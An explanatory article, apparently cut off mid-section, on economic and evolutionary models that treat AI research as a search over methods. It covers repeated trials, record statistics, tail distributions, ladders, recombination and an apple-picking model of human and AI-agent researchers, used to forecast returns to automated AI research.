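# AI research progress modelled as a search over methods and algorithms

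## What it means to model AI research as a search

Much of AI research consists of finding better ways to build and train AI systems. Several formal models, most from economics and evolutionary biology, treat this work as a search in which researchers modify existing methods, test some of the new versions and keep the few that do better. The models differ on where the new versions come from and what limits progress. These differences matter for forecasting how fast AI will improve, especially now that AI systems do part of the searching.

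### A recipe with six modules

A *method* is any reusable way of building or training an AI system. For example, a training recipe might have six modules. The architecture is the layout of the neural network. The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the network's internal numbers as it learns, and the learning-rate schedule sets the size of those adjustments at each stage. Normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to keep them in a workable range. The data mix determines which material the network learns from and in what proportions. The scaling rule determines how a lab splits a bigger budget between a larger network and more data.

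Suppose each of the six modules has five options. The *search space* is then the set of all 5⁶ = 15,625 complete recipes. The *incumbent* is the best recipe the lab knows. A *variant* is a changed version of a method, such as the incumbent with a different optimiser. A *trial*, which economists call a draw, consists of training a variant and scoring the result. A lab that runs a hundred trials will test 0.64% of the space.

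A hundred random picks have only a 1 in 156 chance of including the single best recipe, but about a 63% chance of including at least one from the top 1%. The lab could also change one module of its current recipe at a time. Each recipe has 24 such neighbours (six modules with four alternatives each), so a hundred trials cover four full rounds. If the modules did not affect one another, the lab could find the best recipe in a single round by testing each alternative once and then putting the best option in every slot.

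Choices of method affect one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Adam, an optimiser that makes training more efficient for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Most of the best LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text step by step, used other optimisers. A lab that chose an optimiser while it still used LSTMs would have to reconsider that choice after changing architecture.

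In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) trained all 15,625 versions of a small building block for image-recognition networks, with six connections and five possible operations on each. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the best design classified 94.37% of test images correctly. Random search averaged 93.70%, slightly below the 93.97% of ResNet, a well-known human design. On a harder image set, the best design reached 47.31%, random search 44.57% and ResNet 43.63%. The accuracy lost by searching at random therefore depends on the task as well as on the size of the space. Guidance helps a lot if the aim is to find the very best design. The guided program in *Generative Adversarial Neural Architecture Search* (2021) explored under 3.2% of the space per run and found the top CIFAR-10 design in 9 of 20 runs. Random picks covering the same share would find it in about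 one run in thirty.

These experiments started with a complete list of options. A search space contains only the methods that fit somebody's written description of it. If all five architecture options had been kinds of LSTM, a lab could have tested all 15,625 recipes without trying the Transformer.

### What a search model has to specify

Anyone who models AI research as a search must specify where new variants come from, what resources a trial uses, how noisy its score is, who decides what to test and keep, and what is passed on to later searchers.

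New variants can come from random draws, small changes to the current best method, combinations of parts of two methods, or a language model prompted for ideas. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on automated research agents, separates the "operators" that turn one candidate into new ones from the "search policy" that picks which candidate to build on. It cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which more advanced policies brought no statistically significant gain over a simple greedy one when the operators were held fixed. If this holds generally, a model that describes in detail how candidates are chosen but takes the supply of variants as given focuses on the wrong part of the search.

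Some methods take much more computing to test than others. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve existing machine-learning code and capped each trial at 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so that a hundred trials fit into a few days. Testing a recipe for a large language model takes far more computing, so labs test at small scale and hope the result carries over, though it often doesn't. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

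Chance also affects scores. If a hundred equally good variants differed in score only by chance, the top one would still land about two and a half standard deviations above the average, and a naive lab would mistake its score for an improvement. Zou and colleagues guard against this by measuring the selected code on test data that the agent never saw. Poor execution can also make scores misleading. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, point out that an untuned Transformer can score below an LSTM, which leads a searcher who trusts the scores to keep refining LSTMs.

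The rule for keeping a variant can be simple. The greedy agent that Zou and colleagues tested keeps a change only if its validation score is strictly higher than the incumbent's. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) describes a model by Roberts in which the newcomer must win by a set margin, which would also screen out some lucky scores. Juneja and colleagues instead use a language model to assess, from the records of earlier trials, why each one scored as it did. In their illustration, the language model builds on a candidate that scored only 0.10, because the problem was too little training, and the next attempt scores 0.55. *Research taste* is the skill of picking the experiments most likely to produce useful results before anyone runs them.

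Searches differ in how much later trials inherit from earlier ones. In the economic model in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), later researchers receive only the best technique so far, and a success teaches them nothing about where to look next. Kortum left such lessons out for simplicity, without claiming that they are unimportant. In the system of Juneja and colleagues, each trial starts from the code of an earlier one, and the searcher can look up the hypothesis, logs and score of any previous trial. In the lab with six modules, a searcher with such records would know which ninety-nine recipes lost and why, as well as which one won.

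### Three families of models

Models of *repeated trials* have searchers draw from a pool of possible methods and adopt a draw only if it beats the incumbent. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, writes that breakthroughs become "increasingly hard to find as the technological frontier advances". Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that after K independent draws the chance that the next one sets a record is roughly 1/K, whatever distribution the draws come from. After a hundred draws, the next has about a 1% chance of beating the incumbent. In other models of this family, the search is cumulative, and each trial alters part of the incumbent. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a technology with interacting components and find that it improves more slowly the more components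 each change disturbs. In all these models, draws that beat the incumbent are scarce, and finding each one takes a growing number of failed trials.

*Recombination* models are based on the observation that new methods often combine parts of old ones. With N ingredients, each either included or left out, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes, or about a million for 20 ingredients and a billion for 30. The number grows so quickly that researchers won't run out of combinations, but most are worthless. Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof, hearing these sums in a seminar, asked whether most of the combinations were like chicken ice cream. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman argues that growth is limited by the ability to process potential ideas into usable form. For an AI lab, that ability depends on having the people and computing power to test ideas.

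In models of *selection with inheritance*, searchers work with a population of methods, copying and modifying the successful ones and dropping the rest. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three versions of this process. In the Darwinian version, individuals cannot change their behaviour, and a good behaviour spreads only because those who have it multiply. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In the "agent-directed" version, they generate several variants of themselves, test these, keep the best and decide how many to make. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start, so it is limited by the supply of good starting material. Once agents direct their own search, the limit is how well they evaluate variants, because with a faulty measure of success, extra variants only move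 the population faster towards the wrong goal.

Actual research mixes the families. The automated system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) uses both selection and recombination: it selects earlier ideas that beat the baseline and asks a language model to combine their strengths. It also asks for completely new ideas, which take up half of its effort at the start and less later.

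### Measuring an improvement

Researchers usually compare methods by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If the current method needs 8 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach a certain accuracy and a variant needs 2 × 10²¹, the variant's gain is 4. A lab that adopts the variant and still uses the full 8 × 10²¹ operations can expect roughly the performance that the old method would have reached with 3.2 × 10²². Epoch AI and others call this larger figure "effective compute".

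The gain from a new method need not be the same at every scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, one number describes the improvement. If f rises with C, the improvement is *scale-dependent*, and any single figure holds only for the amount of compute at which it was measured. Epoch AI reads their experiments as showing a gain from LSTMs to Transformers of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at thirty times as many.

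The gain from combining changes can also differ from the product of their separate gains. A change worth 2× and another worth 3× would give 6× together if they were independent. But when Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separately measured gains of the steps from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, they got 21.7×, while all the steps together gave 7.9×. A forecaster who multiplies a list of published improvements will probably overstate the total.

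### Search models and trend lines

Many forecasts extend the past growth of efficiency into the future: E(t) = E₀ × gᵗ, where E₀ is today's efficiency and g is the factor by which it grows each year (published estimates mostly put growth at several-fold a year). The Epoch AI essay's author admits to having modelled progress this way in an earlier paper, as an exponential that depends on time alone. A search model instead derives the growth from researchers, trials and methods, none of which appear in this formula.

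Measured efficiency can grow even when nobody discovers anything new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers with one fixed improvement, a "mixture of experts", trained with more compute every year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year, but only because the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs widens with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at 2× throughout.

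Even where discovery drives the trend, past progress alone is not enough to predict future progress, which also depends on how many trials are run. In the simplest case of Kortum's model, the efficiency of the best method rises in proportion to the total number of trials so far. If a lab's total has doubled every year, efficiency has too, and extending the trend line predicts another doubling each year. But if the lab then runs only as many trials each year as it did in the latest year, the model predicts that efficiency will grow by a factor of 1.5 in the first year, 1.33 in the second and 1.25 in the third. If automated researchers instead run ten times the latest year's number of trials, and keep to that higher number every year, efficiency grows by a factor of 6 in the first year but only about 1.83 in the second, which is slower than the original doubling.

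Kortum's model reproduces steady growth, but this is weak evidence for it because Kortum chose the distribution of undiscovered techniques to produce that result. The model also gives predictions for situations without historical precedent. Forecasters now face one, because AI agents can multiply a field's research workforce as no field could before. Lo and Zhao recount how OpenAI set roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, and had a solution in about 88 hours.

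In a recombination model of AI research, having ten times as many sources of ideas achieves little unless the capacity to test ideas grows too. In Lo and Zhao's model, more variants always speed up adaptation, but at best the benefit grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. More skilful searchers help in a different way, by getting more out of the same number of trials.

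Forecasters often summarize all this with the *returns to research effort*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Some count only researchers as effort, while others add *experiment compute*, the computing power a lab uses to test ideas. The number matters most if AI systems take over the research, because better methods then increase the supply of researchers. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1, because each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and the feedback dies out if it is below 1. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1.

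## Research as repeated trials

In Kortum's version of repeated trials, each researcher draws new techniques from a fixed pool at a steady average rate. Kortum assumes that a technique stays usable forever once found, so the quality of the best known technique never falls. The pool of undiscovered techniques does not change as researchers draw from it.

Kortum's model was meant to explain why research employment in the United States grew about sixfold over four decades while the number of patents per year and the rate of productivity growth stayed roughly constant. The standard models of the time tied growth to the number of researchers, so six times as many researchers should have made growth six times as fast. In Kortum's model, each researcher's chance of finding an improvement falls over time, and the extra researchers only make up for that decline.

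### Why records become rare

The 1/K chance of a record follows from symmetry. Suppose a lab has run K trials and is about to run one more, with all K + 1 results drawn independently from the same distribution and no two equal. The last trial differs from the others only in its date, so each of the K + 1 trials is equally likely to be the best. The new trial therefore has a 1/(K + 1) chance of setting a record, which is approximately 1/K when K is large.

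The expected number of records after K trials is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is close to the natural logarithm of K plus 0.58. A hundred trials produce about 5 records, ten thousand about 10 and a million about 14. The waits between records get longer. The chance that the next n trials produce no record is K/(K + n), so after 100 trials a lab needs another 100 trials for an even chance of an improvement, and after 10,000 it needs another 10,000.

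If the lab runs the same number of trials every year, it finds records less and less often, but if its cumulative number of trials doubles every year, it finds about 0.7 records a year on average. Kortum explains the flat patent counts in this way. If a patent is a record, the number of patents per year is proportional to current research divided by all past research, and that ratio stays constant when both grow at the same rate.

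The figure 1/K is an average over all the ways the first K trials could have gone, but a particular lab's incumbent may be a lucky find or a mediocre one. Let p be the share of the pool that beats this incumbent, which is also the chance that the next trial beats it. Jones proves that as K grows, the distribution of K × p approaches the exponential distribution with mean 1, so for large K the chance that K × p exceeds any positive number m is about e^(−m).

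p exceeds m/K only if all K trials miss the top m/K of the pool. Each trial misses it with probability 1 − m/K, so all K miss it with probability (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows.

After 1,000 trials, the odds of a record on the next trial average 1 in 1,000, but they vary a lot between labs. For any given lab, there is a 5% chance that the odds are better than 3 in 1,000 and a 10% chance that they are worse than about 1 in 9,500. A lab with a lucky early find can go a very long time without improving on it, even if its researchers are as good as ever. The theorem also covers pools with a hard upper limit on quality, because it only requires quality to vary continuously.

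### How far the best method improves

The pool doesn't affect how often records occur, but it determines how large they are. By Jones's theorem, the best of K trials will usually be near the quality that only 1/K of the pool exceeds.

In a pool with a Pareto tail, the share of methods more than x times as efficient as the starting point is x^(−β), where β is the *tail index*. If the index is 2, one method in 100 is more than 10 times as efficient, and one in 10,000 is more than 100 times as efficient. The best of K trials is then about √K times as efficient as the starting point, because one method in K exceeds that level. A lab must therefore run four times as many trials to double the efficiency of its best method, and sixteen times as many to quadruple it. For a general index, the best efficiency grows as K^(1/β), so a higher index means slower progress.

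In a pool with an exponential tail, the share of methods with a value above x is e^(−x), and the best value found grows only as the logarithm of the number of trials, K. It is about 6.9 after 1,000 trials and 13.8 after 1,000,000, so the additional 999,000 trials only double it. Doubling it again would take a trillion trials in total. Jones works out the growth rules for several other pools, in which growth ranges from fast to very slow.

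| Pool | The best grows roughly with | Rise in the best from 1,000 to 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 2 | √K | 32-fold |
| Lognormal (logarithm has standard deviation 1) | e^√(2 ln K) | about 5-fold |
| Exponential | ln K | 2-fold |
| Normal (measured from the average) | √(ln K) | about 1.5-fold |

Kortum needed the Pareto tail because a steady flow of records produces steady growth only if each record is, on average, the same percentage improvement. Among the methods that beat an incumbent of quality x, the share that beat it by a factor of y or more must be the same for every x. This holds only if the probability of a method exceeding quality x is proportional to a power of x. With an index of 2, half of all records improve on the incumbent by at least 41%, however good it is. With an exponential tail, each record adds the same absolute amount on average, so the improvement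 falls from about 14% of the incumbent after 1,000 trials to 7% after 1,000,000.

Thin tails therefore require a growing flow of records to keep growth steady, and Jones uses this difference to test Kortum's model. Patents to US inventors stood at about 40,000 a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts, but by 2019 they had reached 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. If each patent were still the same percentage improvement, economic growth would be about eight times faster, which it isn't. Changes in patent law may have made patents easier to get, but Jones finds that patents rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, mostly before those changes. He concludes that thin tails combined with an explosive increase in the number of trials fit the data better. Recombination could supply that increase.

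Even if the tail is Pareto, the index is hard to estimate. From 1957 to 1989, the number of scientists and engineers in US industry grew by 3.6% a year and manufacturing productivity by 2.0%, which would imply an index of about 1.8 if research caused all of the productivity growth. But the statistical studies that Kortum cites generally find that 1% more accumulated research raises productivity by less than 0.1%. That implies an index above 10, at which doubling the best result takes over a thousand times as many trials. In Kortum's calibration with these lower estimates, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of productivity growth. These figures describe industry as a whole, and the pool of AI methods may be quite different.

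The choice of unit also changes how quickly returns appear to diminish. If the *logarithm* of efficiency has an exponential tail, efficiency itself has a Pareto tail. Suppose a lab counts efficiency in doublings, so that a method eight times as efficient as the starting point scores 3, and suppose each further doubling is four times as rare. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trials, the lab's best score rises from about 5 to about 10. A chart of the scores would show sharply diminishing returns, even though efficiency has risen 32-fold and the pool is still a Pareto pool with an index of 2.

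Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, suggest measuring research output in the unit that eventually grows exponentially when research inputs do. For Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes how researchers converted gains in Elo, the chess rating scale, into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains. Compute-equivalent gains measure improvements in AI methods the same way. Choosing a unit for its exponential growth is sensible, but it selects the unit in which the forecasters' law can hold, so a good fit afterwards is only weak evidence for the law.

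### From trials to the forecasters' law

Let A be the efficiency of the best method and E the number of trials per year. With a Pareto tail, A = K^(1/β), so A grows at 1/β times the growth rate of K. K increases by E each year, so its growth rate is E/K, and since A = K^(1/β), K is the same as A^β. Putting these together gives

growth rate of A = (1/β) × A^(−β) × E.

Forecasters use a slightly more general form, which Erdil and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Jones:

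growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × E^λ.

In this version E can stand for any measure of research effort. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as methods improve. The exponent λ allows the number of distinct trials to grow more slowly than effort, for example because two teams try the same variant. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers carry out only twice as many distinct trials in a year. For independent Pareto trials, λ is 1 and β is the tail index. If β and λ are both zero, the growth rate is constant, as in the trend-line forecast.

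The *returns to research effort* are the ratio λ/β. Efficiency A can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so that growth in effort E offsets the rising difficulty. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E. For Pareto trials with an index of 2, the returns are 1/2, so each doubling of the number of trials multiplies efficiency by √2, or about 1.41.

In an exponential pool, the percentage improvement in the best result from 1% more trials shrinks as trials accumulate. It is about 0.14% after 1,000 trials and about 0.07% after 1,000,000. A forecaster who estimated these returns early on and assumed they would stay constant would predict too much progress, and might see no sign of the decline in the early data.

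If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, effort is proportional to efficiency. Substituting A for E in the law makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so the growth rate rises only if λ is larger than β, which is why the threshold for the returns is 1. In independent Pareto trials λ is 1, so the growth rate rises only if the tail index is below 1. A pool with such an index has no finite average, because a few extreme methods outweigh all the rest.

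Some forecasting models nonetheless use values in this range. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, derives a β of 0.32 from a λ of 0.4 and returns of 1.25, and treats β as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. If the pool were fixed, a β of 0.32 would mean that ten times as many distinct trials yield a method over 1,000 times better. It seems more likely that research improves the pool itself, an effect the derivation above leaves out.

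The derivation also measures research effort in trials, whereas most data measure it in researchers or money. If AI agents let every researcher run ten times as many trials, a headcount would show no change in effort.

### Ladders

In a ladder model, each success multiplies the quality of the best existing version, and the next search starts from that new level. *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989) models an economy with many products, each climbing its own ladder at random. Some climb faster than others, but the economy as a whole grows at a constant rate.

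Suppose one trial in 100 succeeds and every success raises efficiency by 10%. Every thousand trials then produce about ten successes and multiply efficiency by about 2.6, however many trials came before. Two thousand trials multiply it by 6.7 and three thousand by 17. In the terms of the forecasters' law, β is zero, so a constant number of trials per year produces exponential growth, and doubling that number permanently doubles the growth rate. The sixfold rise in US research employment contradicts this prediction, at least for the economy as a whole.

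*Innovation as a search process*, a set of notes on Kortum's model, shows how close the two approaches are. Discoveries are drawn from a Pareto distribution with a floor, the lowest quality a new discovery can have. The chance that a discovery beats the incumbent is the ratio of the floor to the incumbent, raised to the power of the tail index. If the floor is fixed, this chance falls toward zero as the incumbent improves, and growth stops unless the number of researchers keeps rising. If the floor is always a tenth of the incumbent's quality and the index is 2, one discovery in 100 beats the incumbent however good the incumbent is, which turns the search into a ladder. The notes justify a rising floor on the grounds that researchers learn from the state of the art and aim at techniques that nobody would have thought of earlier.

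The floor could also rise more slowly than the incumbent. Suppose it becomes 8 times better whenever the incumbent becomes 16 times better. With an index of 2, each 16-fold improvement cuts the chance of success to a quarter, which corresponds to a β of 0.5 and returns of 2. An ordinary pool can therefore produce returns above 1 if research keeps raising its floor.

Data on efficiency and effort alone can't show whether a low β comes from a fixed pool where good methods are common or from a pool where they are rare but which keeps improving. The difference could matter a lot for forecasts about automated research. If most progress comes from human insight and AI agents mostly sample what is already within reach, returns estimated from human research are weak evidence about the returns to research by agents.

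### Searchers with different reach

The models so far treat all searchers as alike, apart from how many trials they run. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. The undiscovered improvements are apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them. AI agents find apples faster for the same money but can reach only the lower part of the tree, which holds a share h of the apples. If x is the amount spent on human search, y the amount spent on agents, and p and q the rates at which humans and agents find the apples within their reach, then

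share of apples remaining = h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px).

The first term counts the low apples, which both agents and humans can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only humans can pick. The table assumes a reach of 0.4, an agent rate of 5, a human rate of 1, and one unit of human effort already put into the search. It shows the share of the original apples left after that effort and after some further effort.

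| Effort spent so far | Low apples left | High apples left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human | 14.7% | 22.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 human, 1 agent | 0.1% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| 1 human, 2 agent | under 0.001% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| 2 human, 1 agent | 0.04% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| 1.5 human | 8.9% | 13.3% | 22.2% |

The first unit of agent effort picks 14.6% of the crop, but the second picks only 0.1% because almost nothing within the agents' reach is left. If the lab had spent the second unit on humans instead, it would have gained 14%.

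Two of the rows have the same total, 22.2%, though one lab used agents and the other didn't. The two trees are equally good for a human searcher, since another unit of human effort picks 63% of whatever remains on either. But another unit of agent effort picks 8.8% of the original crop from the tree that only humans have worked on, and 0.1% from the other. A forecaster therefore can't predict what agents will add from a single number for the state of knowledge, such as total efficiency, without also knowing how many of the remaining improvements agents can reach. One number is enough in Kortum's model because everybody draws from the same pool, so only the quality of the incumbent matters about past searches.

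Cunningham and Shetty also connect their model to the forecasters' law by defining A as a power of ln(1/share remaining). With this definition, human effort on its own has constant returns, as in the law. The returns to agent effort decline, and a law fitted to decades of human research would not show this decline. In the example, the first unit of agent effort does as much as half a unit of human effort, and the second does less than 1/200 of a unit.

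A lab gets the most apples for its money by starting with agents if hq is larger than p, then switching to humans once agent spending reaches (1/q) × ln[h(q − p)/((1 − h)p)]. It then stays with humans until better agents arrive. With the numbers above, the switch comes at only about 0.2 units of agent spending, when agents have cleared about 62% of the low apples. This threshold doesn't depend on how much the lab has already spent on humans.

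Better agents can reach higher fruit. If a new AI model extends the reach from 0.4 to 0.6, the next unit of agent effort in the example picks 7.4% of the crop, compared with 0.1% for the old agents. Progress made by agents alone therefore jumps with each new generation, whereas in most models of automated research better AI permanently speeds up progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to see in aggregate data, partly because labs release models so often and partly because human discoveries create new openings for agents. The equation leaves out these new openings because it fixes the amount of fruit on the tree.

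In a further version of the model, the apples that each generation of agents picks determine how far the next generation can reach. Agents can then sustain progress without human help if each apple they pick extends their reach enough to expose more than one new apple. This depends on how densely the apples, which represent improvements, are packed just above the agents' current reach. Past growth rates are a poor guide to this density because they come mostly from searchers who could already reach the whole tree.

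How abruptly agents run out of apples to pick depends heavily on the sharp line between low and high apples. If agents could also find the high ones, but a hundred times more slowly than the low ones, the second unit of agent effort would pick about 1.1% of the crop, roughly ten times as much as when they can find only low ones. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers, and it assumes that progress depends only on thinking and isn't limited by compute for experiments.

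### Dependent trials, moving pools and directed search

Real trials are rarely independent, because recipes that share most of their components tend to perform alike. If 1,000 trials fall into 100 groups of near-copies, the lab has in effect run about 100 trials. That lowers the best result but doesn't change the growth rules. Jones similarly argues that blocks of similar trials can count as independent trials if the correlation between recipes falls off quickly. This doesn't apply to a lab that starts every trial from its current best recipe, because those trials all remain correlated with that recipe. A ladder describes them better than a fixed pool does.

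A related objection is that the pool changes over time, since nobody in 1900 could have drawn the smartphone from it. Jones answers that the set of all possible technologies can be fixed even if people must discover telephones and semiconductors before smartphones. That is fair, but the odds of success depend on the technologies researchers can reach now. Kortum accepts in the published version that the distributions shift if researchers learn from past research. Buera and Oberfield (2015), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, model this by having innovators combine new ideas with insights from other industries or countries. Kortum's fixed pool is the special case in which those insights contribute nothing.

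The pool might also shrink. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, criticise growth models for treating the difficulty of discovery as a property of the ideas alone, so that the research community matters only through its size. They tracked ideas across 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, counting a noun as an idea if it appeared in the abstracts of at least ten papers in two consecutive years. After each big breakthrough, the number of ideas in use climbed towards a higher ceiling and then fell below it. The fall was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 vision model that set off the deep-learning boom, and severe after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues think researchers crowd into the winning approach and abandon the alternatives that would have led to its successor.

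If the study's findings are right, more effort can make the next success less likely. A fixed-pool model can't reproduce this with any λ and β above zero. But nouns are a rough stand-in for methods, because a field that settles on a common vocabulary will use fewer of them even if its methods keep improving just as fast. The study also doesn't measure how much any idea improved performance.

Researchers would probably object first that they don't draw at random. They have theories about what will work, and they drop most bad ideas without testing them. In Kortum's model, researchers can't even choose which product to work on, which Kortum calls a strong assumption made to keep the model tractable. Jones compares good researchers to chess grandmasters, who sort through enormous numbers of possible lines and often find the move that a computer picks after searching far more.

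The model can easily include some kinds of directed search. Suppose a lab that has run 1,000 undirected trials learns to rule out nine in ten candidates beforehand without losing any good ones. Each trial is now equivalent to ten undirected trials, so the chance that the next one sets a record rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. After another 1,000 trials, the lab has tested or ruled out 11,000 candidates, and the chance has fallen to about 1 in 1,100. With a Pareto index of 2, the filter eventually makes the best method about 3.2 times better than it would have been, but each further doubling of performance still takes four times as many trials. The lab's judgement of candidates would have to keep improving along with its methods to lower β.

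*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues that automated research often lacks any direction. When agents see only a final score, they sample blindly, like a program that tests software by feeding it random inputs. Better testing programs record which parts of the code each input reaches, so they can build on partial progress long before they find a bug. The paper proposes an equivalent signal for research, and an agent that tracked its intermediate progress discovered a hidden law in a simulated physics environment. The paper also proposes controlled tests of whether such feedback yields more confirmed discoveries than repeated sampling with the same resources.

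## Research as the recombination of existing methods

In recombination models, each successful method can be combined with others to make new ones. The number of possible variants therefore grows with the number of past successes, which may make up for improvements becoming rarer.

### More pairs than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman compares research to cross-pollinating plant varieties at an agricultural station. Researchers take two old ideas, try to combine them and sometimes get a useful new one. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many ideas make about a hundred times as many pairs.

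*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of all pairs are useful. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, and the process repeats.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 |
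| 4 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million |

The stock of ideas grows by 40–50% in each of the first three rounds, which looks like ordinary exponential growth, but it grows more than ninefold in the sixth.

Suppose a lab can test only 20,000 pairs per round. It tests every pair in the first three rounds but leaves about 8,000 untested in the fourth. From then on it finds 200 new ideas per round, however many pairs are available, and can find ideas faster only by testing more pairs per round. If it spends a fixed share of the revenue from its ideas on further tests, ideas and testing capacity grow together at a steady exponential rate.

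In Weitzman's formal model, a pair's chance of success depends on how much money it receives. Let H be the number of untried pairs, S the total research budget, and π(S/H) the chance that a pair proves useful when all pairs get equal shares. The number of new ideas is then H × π(S/H). If π(x) is x/(1 + x) and the budget is 100, for example, a hundred pairs yield 50 ideas, a thousand yield 91 and ten thousand yield 99, but the total never exceeds 100. When there are many pairs, each gets so little money that its chance of success is nearly proportional to its funding, so adding more pairs barely changes the number of new ideas.

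Steady growth in this model also requires the share of pairs that are useful to stay constant. According to the essay, growth can stop if complex ideas are harder to combine, and can become explosive if better tools make combining easier. Automated researchers could affect both the number of tests and the share that succeed.

### Recipes from a list of ingredients

Jones allows combinations of any size and lets their quality vary. If quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of K combinations has a value of about ln K. This grows slowly with K, but the number of combinations grows fast enough to make up for it. N ingredients give 2ᴺ combinations, and the best of these has a value of about N × ln 2, or 0.69 × N. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore doubles the value of the best combination.

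| Ingredients | Recipes | Best in an exponential pool | Best in a normal pool | Best in a Pareto pool, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 | 4.8 | 1,024 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 | 7.0 | about 1 million |

If the list of ingredients grows by 3% a year, the best recipe in the exponential pool improves by 3% a year. In the normal pool, it improves by about half that in the long run, and in the Pareto pool, growth keeps accelerating. Jones finds that even the lognormal distribution has too thick a tail for steady growth, while some other distributions have tails that are too thin. Jones's model therefore replaces Kortum's Pareto assumption with a different assumption about the tail.

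If the efficiency of AI methods, measured in doublings, follows an exponential distribution, then efficiency itself follows a Pareto distribution. In that case, testing every recipe that can be made from an exponentially growing list of ingredients would make efficiency grow faster than exponentially. Steady growth in measured efficiency would then mean that the list grows more slowly or that labs test only a small share of the possible recipes. In an earlier model by Acemoglu and Azar, which Jones builds on, one new ingredient per period is enough for steady exponential growth when recipes are drawn from a Pareto distribution.

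The resources needed for testing are a bigger problem. The 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes and the 41st about a trillion. In Jones's model, researchers who take on a new ingredient learn the quality of every recipe it makes possible, however many there are. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that this conflicts with Weitzman's account. If every test uses real resources, and resources grow only exponentially, testing can't keep up with the number of recipes and progress slows down.

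Jones answers that researchers may be able to discard bad recipes, such as chicken ice cream, quickly and spend their time on the good ones. In the simplest version of the model, the number of good recipes per researcher stays constant. Jones also notes that research teams have grown along with the number of technologies per patent, perhaps because recipes have become harder to evaluate.

Recombination is only a partly convincing answer for AI methods, because labs often can't tell whether a change helps until they have trained a model with it. A lab that can run a million trials can test every recipe from 20 ingredients, but a thousand times as many trials would cover only 30 ingredients. Unless the lab can reject nearly all recipes without a trial, its progress through recombination is still logarithmic, as in any other search of an exponential pool.

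*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models the difficulty of finding good combinations. A single researcher can use A^φ of the A existing pieces of knowledge, and these can be combined in Z = 2^(A^φ) ways. The researcher's discoveries are proportional to (Z^θ − 1)/θ, or to ln Z if θ is zero. When θ is higher, more of the possible combinations lead to discoveries.

If there are 10,000 pieces of knowledge and φ is 0.5, each researcher can use 100 of them. Raising φ to 0.55, for example with a better search engine, gives access to 158 pieces and, if θ is zero, increases discoveries by 58%. But raising θ from zero to 0.1 with φ still at 0.5, perhaps with an AI system that predicts which combinations will work, increases them almost 150-fold. In this model, AI could have a modest or an enormous effect, depending on a parameter that is very hard to measure. Prediction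 has limits, however. As the essay notes, 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Many small ideas or a few large ones

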